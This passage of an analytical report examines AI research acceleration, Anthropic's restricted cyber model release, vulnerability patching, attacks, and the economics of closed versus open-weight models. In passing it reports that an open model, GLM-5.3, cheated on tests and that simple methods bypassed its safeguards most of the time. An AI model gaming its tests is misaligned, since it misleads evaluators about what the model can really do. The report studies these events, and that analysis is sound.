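| Speeds up to 1.9 times at once | 2.1 months | 4 |

METR dates the change of pace to October 2025, more than a year ago. If open-model developers had kept their old pace, their models should now be nearly eight months behind. By the usual measures, the lag averaged about three and a half months before October 2025, was four to six months in early 2026, and was about three months on December 3. So open-model developers must have sped up too, at least on public benchmarks.

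That conclusion is weaker than it looks, for three reasons. First, open models have been 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Second, the published lag compares them with released models, while the clearest evidence of Anthropic's acceleration is in unreleased ones. Third, most of the acceleration that METR credits to AI is recent. In one of its calculations, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May. If that factor rose steadily to 1.7 by November, and the followers got no help from AI at all, a lag of four months would have grown to only five. That one-month increase is smaller than the differences between estimates of the lag.

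An earlier acceleration spread widely. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around the time developers moved to reasoning models, which are trained with more reinforcement learning and use more computing power to answer. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives models five tries to write working code without outside tools, perhaps because developers had not trained for such conditions. DeepSeek reproduced the reasoning approach within months, and the lag of open models did not grow into years. But a training method is easier to copy than a private AI research assistant, so the next acceleration may not spread as quickly.

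### The same help, some months later

By the usual measures, a laboratory with enough chips can now download a model about as good as the one the leaders were selling two or three months ago. If its staff use that model as well as Anthropic's staff used theirs, they get the same speed-up two or three months late. The lag then stays constant, as in the third row of the table, while the capability gap nearly doubles. If the laboratory started even later, the lag would be longer but still constant.

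The relevant delay is longer than the public lag because Anthropic's researchers use unreleased models. By the AI Futures Project's figures, Anthropic had a speed-up of 1.7 in November, while a follower with a research assistant six months older would have had 1.2, so Anthropic would have been moving about 40% faster. This difference closes if AI's usefulness for research levels off and widens if each new model adds more than the last, which again depends on whether progress feeds on itself (r above 1).

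Some competitors have alternatives to downloaded weights. OpenAI has its own unreleased models, and anyone can pay to use Claude unless Anthropic blocks the work. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI helps Google DeepMind's researchers much less than it helps Anthropic's, because Google's models are worse at coding and machine-learning research. But it also says that many Google staff may be using Anthropic's models as part of a deal over chips. If so, a company can sell its AI research help to a direct competitor.

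Know-how could be harder to share than models. Researchers need software to run thousands of agents at once, ways to check the agents' results, and a sense of which tasks to trust them with. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it considers some of this knowledge valuable to others and not yet widely known, though it may also have redacted things out of caution. Know-how can still spread when employees change jobs, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps its weights.

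### Why chips make the help unequal

How much a follower loses by having fewer chips depends on how easily researchers can make up for the shortage. Suppose two laboratories have the same number of researchers, but one has only a tenth as many chips, as some Chinese developers do. Both then get an AI research assistant that multiplies their labor by ten.

With the formula that weights labor at 0.55 and chips at 0.45, both laboratories speed up by a factor of about 3.5, so the one with fewer chips stays as far behind in relative terms as it was before. If chips and labor are poor substitutes, with the substitution parameter ρ at −0.5 and equal weights, the laboratory with more chips speeds up by a factor of 2.3 and the other by only 1.4. The laboratory with fewer chips already had more ideas than it could test, so additional ideas help it less.

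Even the version with equal gains overstates how well the follower would do, because it assumes that running the assistant takes no compute. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth as many copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at the same speed. It also has to divide those chips between research agents and the experiments they propose.

Public weights give followers a good research assistant sooner, but they can do little to make it more useful to those without chips, so they only partly equalize research help. A large American company that has fallen behind in models may gain more from public weights than a small Chinese company that has kept up.

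### Measurements that would show a lead pulling away

The most useful step would be to repeat METR's analysis separately for each developer. For Anthropic, METR used the date most employees got each model, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. With the same dates from OpenAI, Google and Moonshot AI, researchers could compare the companies' rates of progress. Anthropic is pulling away if its rate stays above the others' for a year or so and their lag in months also grows. A growing capability gap alone doesn't show this, since the gap also grows when all the companies speed up.

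To measure how far open-weight models lag, someone would have to test each new release on private questions, several times a year, with a well-configured host. If the pace at the leaders has doubled, followers are sharing in the speed-up if their lag on those tests stays about the same, but not if it grows by three or four months a year.

The amount of computing power each laboratory needs to train a model to a fixed level of capability would show how much its algorithms have improved, separately from its spending on chips. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not publish them. Knowing how many chips each company gives its researchers would help settle Tadepalli's objection.

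None of these would isolate the value of having the better assistant. Anthropic could measure that by randomly assigning some research teams to its newest internal model and others to a model no better than the best public one for a few weeks, giving both groups the same number of chips and the same kinds of problems. If the teams with the weaker model got nearly as much done, a research assistant some months ahead of the public one would add little. A large difference would mean that the leader's private model was giving it an advantage followers couldn't download. Anthropic could publish the result without revealing how either model was trained.

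## What a head start of months was worth in cybersecurity

Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first is the clearest case so far of a laboratory using its lead for a specific purpose. Outsiders can check some of the results because companies publish their fixes and governments track attacks.

### First use for defenders

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an intruder do something its makers didn't intend. Software makers fix vulnerabilities with updates called patches, which protect only people who install them. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities can help both intruders and software makers.

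Anthropic called its restricted program Project Glasswing. The members were mostly large technology companies, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, calls this approach differential access, meaning that trusted defenders get a dangerous ability before anyone else.

The value of such a program depends on whether defenders can finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model. Defenders have to find each vulnerability, confirm that it is real, write a patch and persuade people to install it.

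### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the fullest outside review of the model. An attacker has to find a vulnerability and then build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it, and the review treats these two steps separately.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single score for exploit-building. On that score, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Some early comparisons found the two models level, but they used a weaker early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports the British government's AI Security Institute's own tests, also describes a step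 up in a field that was already improving quickly.

It is less clear how much the model improved on older ones at finding vulnerabilities. Twenty-one notable organizations published 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers. But spending on the search also rose sharply, so older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities for the same money. The security startup AISLE says that some small open models can recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased.

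The program curl was a hard test because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in searching was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked vulnerabilities better. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denied that it was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

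If Epoch AI is right, defenders with enough money could have done much of their search for vulnerabilities using models already on sale. In that case, the restriction mattered mainly because it kept the model best at building exploits away from attackers.

### How long the head start lasted

Glasswing members had exclusive access to the model for about two months, until the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. Even before that, anyone could pay to use GPT-5.5, which had part of the same ability, and no catastrophe followed. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that progress in public weights had made the dispute about restricting the model irrelevant.

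In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI published the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the restricted release had let defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models, but that "those models have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

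Two reports estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity: AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry.

| Estimate | Open-weight models tested | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
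| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

In the July estimate, GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on short tasks that each test one skill and nearly 7 months behind on simulated attacks that take many steps, although AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Epoch AI's higher figure would fit with followers needing longer to match an unusually big jump, but the two organizations used different tests, so the rise may not be real.

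These lags are longer than the four months or so that Epoch AI measured for general ability. They also cast doubt on Anthropic's statement that comparable models had arrived. Counting back six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even counting back from Epoch AI's October article gives only March or April. GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but probably not as well.

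Test scores may also overstate GLM-5.3's abilities. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks in some tests but broke the instructions in others. Defenders therefore had at least four months before the public could download a similar model, and probably longer before the public could download an equally capable one.

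### What defenders repaired

Companies that maintain their own products fixed many vulnerabilities. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credited language models for the volume.

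Open-source software, which much of the internet depends on, has fared worse. Anthropic used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it keeps a public ledger of what they found. Openwall (2026), a mailing list for security specialists, quoted the May totals. Later totals come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard and from the security firm VulnCheck, which has published critical counts of the same ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, reported VulnCheck's November count.

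| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 22 | Anthropic | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| About September | VulnCheck | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| November 2 | Anthropic | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| November | VulnCheck | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

VulnCheck's November count consists of 217 vulnerabilities that the ledger marks as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic has reported. The two November counts include almost the same number of reports but differ threefold in the number of fixes. This is probably partly because details of each vulnerability appear in the ledger in stages, so individual entries may not yet show some fixes that Anthropic knows about. On either count, maintainers have not yet fixed the large majority of the vulnerabilities.

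Timing explains some of the shortfall, since Anthropic sent most of the reports after May. But even if all 629 fixes had gone to vulnerabilities reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only about 40% of that group in more than five months. They fixed about 100 a month between May and November, and at that pace the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years.

That overstates the problem somewhat. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, and some may be false alarms. Maintainers may also reasonably decide that a real vulnerability isn't worth fixing, for example because it is in code that attackers can't normally reach. The totals are also hard to compare over time because Anthropic removed many duplicates in November, which lowered the number of reports, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

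Reviewing and patching vulnerabilities now takes longer than finding them. Claude models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by November 2, and outside security firms had reviewed about a sixth of them and judged 94% of those to be real. Anthropic says human review limits how many it can report, and that it lacks the capacity to report many that people have already confirmed. Maintainers, often volunteers, then have to write and test the patches.

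Even a finished patch may not protect anyone for some time. Anthropic notes that its count of fixes doesn't show how many users have installed them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could exploit vulnerabilities whose fixes a software maker had published but not yet delivered to users.

### What attackers did

Attackers made little visible use of the new abilities through the summer. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, a report for the news site The Record, Martin (2026) wrote that software makers were patching at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by late September. One explanation, which Sanabria (2026) offered that month in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, is that criminals have little reason to look for new vulnerabilities while years-old ones still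 bring in easy money.

On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organizations in several sectors had described incidents. The attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally built for testing defenses, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. In October one such tool was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission. The FBI has said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use that tool.

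The NCSC said the attackers were faster, cheaper and more persistent than people working without these tools, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. It thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that experts were not yet seeing a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that they expected one soon. Both statements could be true if attackers were using AI on old weaknesses rather than new ones. In that case, most of the autumn's attacks didn't depend on the ability that Anthropic had held back.

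Public weights probably contributed, since the rise began soon after GLM-5.3 came out and the NCSC names open models as a cause. Open models are cheap as well as hard to control. AISI calculated that a long test run at list prices cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was by far the weakest of these models. An attacker who tries the same well-known weaknesses against thousands of organizations may care more about price than about having the best model. But some attackers would have had help without public weights, because access to closed models was being resold.

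These events led Lambert (2026), a prominent defender of open models, to reconsider in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October". He saw reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs, but he expected the number of vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time.

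### Whether the months mattered

Arguably, the months mattered because defenders got to act first. Without the restriction, attackers could have had Mythos Preview in April, when software makers had fixed almost none of the vulnerabilities it would find. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, the largest companies had been patching at record rates for months. Fixed vulnerabilities also stay fixed after attackers get the same model, so the benefit lasts longer than the lead.

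However, repairs have taken longer than the lag, at least in open-source software. Four to seven months was enough to find tens of thousands of possible vulnerabilities, but not to fix even half of those that Anthropic had reported by May. Some of the findings weren't exclusive either. VulnCheck noticed that several patches in the ledger seemed to predate Anthropic's report, and in one case AISLE had found the vulnerability and supplied the fix first. The head start also didn't make organizations with poor basic security any safer from the autumn's attacks, which used weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

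Both arguments are right about different software. The head start was probably worth a lot to a company that writes a product, finds its vulnerabilities and updates its customers automatically, because it can complete the repair within the lag. It was worth much less to a volunteer project with hundreds of unread reports, or to a hospital that installs updates twice a year. Such organizations would gain more from money and staff for repairs than from another month of exclusive access to a better model.

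The effect of the restriction itself is harder to measure. Glasswing combined early access with a large budget and heavy publicity, and any of these could have caused the surge in patches. GPT-5.5 is the nearest comparison, since OpenAI sold it widely and nothing disastrous happened. But it was worse at building exploits and had safeguards, so its release doesn't show that Mythos Preview would have been harmless without safeguards. If attackers had little need for new vulnerabilities, the absence of a catastrophe is also poor evidence that the restriction prevented one.

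On December 1, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged organizations to reassess their risk. The NCSC advised them to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the hardest simulated attack that AISI has built, which contained no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. If open models stay six to seven months behind, one will reach this level around the middle of 2027, probably before maintainers have worked through the reports from 2026.

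### Other fields and other states

A lead of a few months usually gives more lasting protection in cybersecurity than in other fields, unless defenders in those fields have prepared in advance. A software maker can send a repair to millions of computers at almost no cost. If the danger were a model that helped people make biological weapons, defenders would have to develop, manufacture and distribute vaccines or protective equipment, and a few months would cover less of that work.

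Attackers in cybersecurity also had an easy alternative, because so many old weaknesses remained open. Where attackers have no such alternative, they would have more reason to adopt a new ability as soon as they could download it.

The case is also weak evidence about commercial advantage or compounding, because Anthropic gave its best tool to other companies to protect themselves with and didn't try to use it to take their business. Glasswing shows that a company can share a lead while it lasts, at considerable cost to itself.

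The restriction probably delayed states less than criminals. About 75% of the incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure that the NCSC handled in the year to May 2026, before GLM-5.3 existed, had suspected links to states, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* from RUSI, a British defense think tank. States such as Russia and China have skilled hackers, and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group has reported significant progress on its own system for finding vulnerabilities. A RUSI commentary concluded that abilities like Mythos's would probably spread. It predicted that the advantage would shift to areas where people still add something AI can't, such as niche skills, attacks on physical systems and the use of insiders.

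A state with an exclusive lead could also have used it to attack. An intelligence service that broke into a rival's networks during those months might have kept its access after the rival had an equally good model, so the gain could have outlasted the lead. But it would have had to exploit vulnerabilities before they were patched, and others sometimes find the same vulnerabilities independently. The public record for 2026 covers repairs and reported attacks, so it contains little about what governments did in secret.

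## Whether money and power have followed the best models or the widest use

Anthropic shared its lead in cybersecurity, but it sells its models for most other kinds of work, and those sales show what customers will pay to be some months ahead of the public models. In 2026 most of the money went to the companies with the best closed models, while developers sent more and more of their work to cheap models that anyone can download. Gains for any country as a whole are much harder to find.

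### Where the money went

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue almost tripled over the same period, to $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

Companies that publish their weights earned far less. The table shows revenue for the first half of 2026 and each company's annual pace in the summer, which is its recent sales scaled up to a full year. The Chinese figures come from Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026), and LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026), a Chinese business report. Anthropic's first-quarter figure comes from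 Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

| Company | Best models | Revenue, January to June | Annual pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Closed | $16.3 billion | Above $65 billion (July) |
| OpenAI | Closed | About $12.4 billion | About $50 billion (September) |
| Z.ai | Open-weight | $142 million | $1.6 billion (August) |
| MiniMax | Open-weight | $117 million | Above $800 million (August) |

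Anthropic earned about 115 times as much as the Chinese company Z.ai in the first half of the year. By August, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about 40 times Z.ai's, so Z.ai was growing faster, though from a much smaller base. LatePost warns that neither Z.ai nor MiniMax has explained exactly what its annualized figure includes.

The comparison between the two American companies also needs a correction because they count some cloud sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and the provider's cut as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Using OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would still be above $15 billion.

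Revenue also understates how much people get out of open models. Anyone can host a published model and keep the income, and a company that runs one on its own machines pays the developer nothing. Cloutier and colleagues report that the hosting company Fireworks alone was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. The sales figures do show that publishing weights is a poor way for a developer to earn money.

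Even so, Z.ai told investors that every sharp increase in its revenue came after a model improved enough to take on new kinds of task. Sales through its online platform rose from about a quarter of its revenue in 2025 to 86.5% in the first half of 2026, after its models became good at programming. Z.ai has an incentive to say that better models bring in money, because it needs to explain to investors why it spends more than twice its revenue on research, but the timing of its growth fits the claim.

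### Why customers didn't simply wait

For most of this period, customers who waited a few months could get an open model as good as the closed one they would have bought, usually for less. Cloutier and colleagues think customers paid for more than the model. Anthropic was the first company to combine a strong model with a good harness, the software that lets a model use tools, run programs and keep working through a long job. Its harness for programmers, Claude Code, became generally available in May 2025. Cloutier and colleagues attribute most of the company's later growth to this combination of model and harness.

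Their best evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests but was worse to use because OpenAI's harness was cruder. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue. By this account, customers were paying for reliable work, which a lead on benchmarks wasn't enough to deliver.

Small differences in reliability matter a great deal on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task 37% of the time (0.99^100). A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes it 13% of the time.

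| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 98% per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2% |

Whether the better model is worth its price depends on how much it costs to check the work. Kimi K3 costs 30% as much as Claude Fable 5, according to Mozilla. On the 100-step task, the 98% model would need 7.5 attempts on average, compared with 2.7 for the better model. If the 98% model had the same price advantage as Kimi K3, its total bill would be slightly lower, as long as checking were free. But if checking one attempt costs more than about a tenth of the price of running the better model once, the better model is cheaper overall. On a 10-step task, that threshold rises to about six times the price of running the better model once. On tasks longer than about 120 steps, the better model is cheaper even if checking is free.

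These success rates are invented, and real models catch some of their own mistakes. If both models corrected half of theirs, they would finish the 100-step task 61% and 37% of the time, which is a smaller advantage. But measurements of real models show a similar sensitivity. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks half the time, but it managed an 80% success rate only on tasks of about one hour, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

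This also qualifies one of the best arguments for open models. Mozilla says, on the basis of time horizons, that closed and open models can both do tasks of under eight hours and that neither can do tasks of more than twelve. That would limit the closed models' advantage to tasks of eight to twelve hours. But a time horizon measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. A customer who needs it to succeed four times out of five has to give it much shorter tasks, so the tasks that only closed models can do reliably enough are ones that fit within an ordinary working day.

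### Where the use went

Open models have gained most visibly on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send each request to any of hundreds of models. In July 2026 the five most used models there, by weekly tokens, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In August, by Mozilla's count, eight of the top ten were open-weight and seven of those were Chinese. Google had received the most requests of any developer for 51 weeks before DeepSeek overtook it on August 3.

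According to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the investment firm Wing, the phone maker Xiaomi has the largest share of tokens, at about 21%, followed by DeepSeek with 17.6% and Anthropic with 15.4%. Google's share fell from about 37% to 13% in a year.

OpenRouter is a biased sample because it attracts developers who compare prices and switch models, and it leaves out people who use ChatGPT or buy Claude directly from Anthropic. Its rankings can also change within days, and a model that gains users quickly can lose them to a cheaper one. In August, Z.ai tested its cheap GLM-5.3-Flash there under another name, and within a week it was the most used model on both OpenRouter and a second platform, with 62 trillion tokens in six days.

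Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue. If open models processed three-quarters of a marketplace's tokens at a tenth of the closed models' price, they would earn 23% of its revenue. Open models can therefore account for most of the use while closed models earn most of the revenue.

The price difference between open-weight and closed models varies a lot. Tunguz (2026), an investor, compared July prices for a typical mix of input and output and found that the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was about 90% cheaper. By Mozilla's figures, the cheapest model in the class of the original GPT-4 now costs about a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months ago, a threefold drop each year.

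Open models are already good enough for most of the developers who use them. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Only 17% named poor performance as an obstacle to using open models, fewer than named hardware costs (27%), security and compliance (26%) or maintenance (24%). Projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, which Mozilla attributes to tooling. Mozilla promotes open software, so this finding runs against its interests. Closed models also come with the security certifications that hospitals and banks ask for. A company with a closed model can therefore keep customers through convenience even after an open model has matched its ability.

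### Price pressure on the leaders

Cloutier and colleagues judge that open models became good enough in the summer of 2026 for much of the programming work that made Anthropic rich. Most of the leading labs' revenue growth came before then, so it is weak evidence of whether customers will keep paying them now that open models have improved.

The first signs are mixed. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The company said lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had cut its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned, and revenue still grew by more than $5 billion. OpenAI grew almost 50% in the third quarter, helped by aggressive price cuts. Its annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue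 Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its own projections.

In the spring, Todd asked whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold each year or slow to OpenAI's rate of growth once Anthropic had won most of the market. Anthropic's growth of 47% in a quarter comes to a factor of 4.7 a year, and OpenAI grew at about the same rate. The two rates seem to have converged, though one quarter can't show whether cheap open models were the cause. It is also harder for a company to double its revenue when it already sells $17 billion a quarter.

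A shortage of chips is also keeping developers of open models from meeting demand cheaply. DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, the first such increase by an open-model developer. Moonshot AI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after it released Kimi K3 because it needed its chips for existing customers. As long as the shortage lasts, the leaders have some protection from price competition that doesn't come from having better models.

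The leaders are also still making losses. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, though it was profitable before stock-based pay and charges for a charitable donation program, with a margin of 15%. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its own adjusted measure, more than its entire revenue. A lead has brought in a lot of sales, but only Anthropic is close to showing that it also brings profit.

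### Users abroad

Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is concerned that America's strategy of betting on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* says Chinese models appeal to users because they offer about 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. It adds that openness has let Chinese models catch up in global reach even though they generally lag in quality.

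The clearest numbers are for Alibaba's Qwen models, which overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that developers had built more than 100,000 other models from Qwen by March 2026. The Asia Society gives figures of 180,000 such models and 700 million downloads.

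The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) says that large American companies such as Airbnb and Coinbase now also use Chinese models, although American executives had hardly noticed them before 2025. It warns that this could prevent American companies from earning back the roughly $700 billion they are spending on data centers and chips this year. The evidence so far does not support this concern, because companies with closed models have gained far more in sales than they have lost to lower prices.

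Downloads are a weak measure of use. Software often downloads a model automatically and repeatedly, and a person who tries a model once counts as much as a hospital that relies on it. The figures are good evidence that developers around the world know Qwen and build on it, but they don't show how much people use it.

### Much more code, a little more software

Software is the first place to look for signs that better models or wider use are making economies more productive, because programmers adopted AI early and heavily. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads of the software did not rise to match.

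This pattern fits the adoption view and suggests that a small improvement in models might currently add little to what reaches customers. If releases rose 1.3 times when coding activity rose 2.8 times, and the same relationship continued, a model that raised coding activity by another 20% would raise releases by about 5%. This is a rough calculation from one pair of numbers, one of which is an upper limit.

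Revenue and output can diverge like this because companies pay for what they expect to gain. Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark because companies wouldn't pay for AI unless it was useful to them. That is a fair argument about usefulness to the buyer, but a company may also buy AI because its competitors have, or while it works out how to use it. The spending then comes years before any benefit.

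### Comparing countries

JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the best models and China as betting on rapid adoption at home and exports of cheap, good-enough technology, especially to developing countries.

The figures on adoption measure different things in different places. More than 100 million people a day use Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, according to the Asia Society. That is about 7% of China's population using one product, but it includes idle conversation as well as work. Mozilla's survey is more useful because it put the same questions to developers everywhere. It asked what obstacles they met, and these were some of the answers:

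| Obstacle | North America | Greater China | Western Europe and Israel | South Asia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of hardware or computing | 26% | 29% | 25% | 28% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 27% | 18% | 20% | 39% |
| Maintenance and updates | 26% | 18% | 27% | 26% |
| Performance not good enough | 15% | 13% | 18% | 22% |
| No major challenges | 21% | 16% | 9% | 5% |

Each region had around 200 to 290 respondents, so differences of less than about seven points could be chance. Developers in Greater China seem to worry less than North Americans about compliance and maintenance, which is consistent with faster deployment there. But North Americans were slightly more likely to report no major problems. The two regions look much more like each other than like South Asia. Western Europe and South America were the only regions where more developers used closed models than open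 ones.

These numbers cover people who already build software with AI. They don't measure how many ordinary firms have changed the way they work, which is what Ding's theory is about. They do suggest that model quality holds back few developers anywhere, so differences between countries are more likely to come from costs, rules and skills.

Public weights also make it harder to test whether better models make a country richer. American companies run Chinese models, and firms in most countries can rent the best American ones. If firms in two countries use the same models, the models' quality can't explain a difference in growth. Wider use would be a more likely cause, but it would still be hard to work out how much of the difference came from AI, since interest rates, energy prices and government spending also affect growth.

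### What a government gets from a company's lead

At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together have sales of about $108 billion a year, a little over a third of 1% of the roughly $30 trillion the American economy produces. Even if customers gained three dollars for every dollar they paid, their gain would equal about 1% of American output, and some of it would go to customers abroad. Only part of that gain comes from the companies' lead of a few months, because customers could have done much of the same work with slightly older models.

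Governments collect little directly from these companies while they make losses. The United States may get infrastructure instead. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power. If a large share of that goes into American data centers, the country will have them whether or not Anthropic's lead lasts. The government could later use that capacity for research or defense, though it would have to buy or requisition it.

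A government that controls the best closed models can also withhold them. Washington put export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June. But foreign customers who see that their access depends on improvised decisions have more reason to prefer a model that nobody can take away. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the erratic controls were undermining Washington's effort to persuade allies to build on American technology, as Chinese models were getting closer in quality and cost much less. Using the lead as leverage may therefore reduce the number of countries that depend on American models.

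Chinese AI companies have many users but little income, and the government's clearest gain so far is industrial. Z.ai says it now runs its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and has cut the cost of each token by 80% since the start of the year. Widely used open models give Chinese chipmakers something to design for, which the Jamestown Foundation counts among Beijing's reasons for supporting the models. That could matter more to China than any company's profits, because some of its leading AI founders estimate that the country is about two years behind the United States in computing power.

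Influence abroad is harder to measure. Daniels and Dohmen (2026) argue in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that Washington should support American open models, adjust its export controls and encourage permissive licenses to counter the influence China hopes to gain. But a downloaded model gives its maker little control over its users. China cannot switch off a copy of Qwen in Nairobi, and Alibaba cannot charge for it. Any lasting influence would have to come through things users keep needing, such as new versions, cloud hosting, chips or technical standards.

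Almost no public evidence links military power to either the best models or the widest use. Even in cybersecurity, the best-documented case, the public record mainly covers repairs and ordinary attacks, with little about what governments did.

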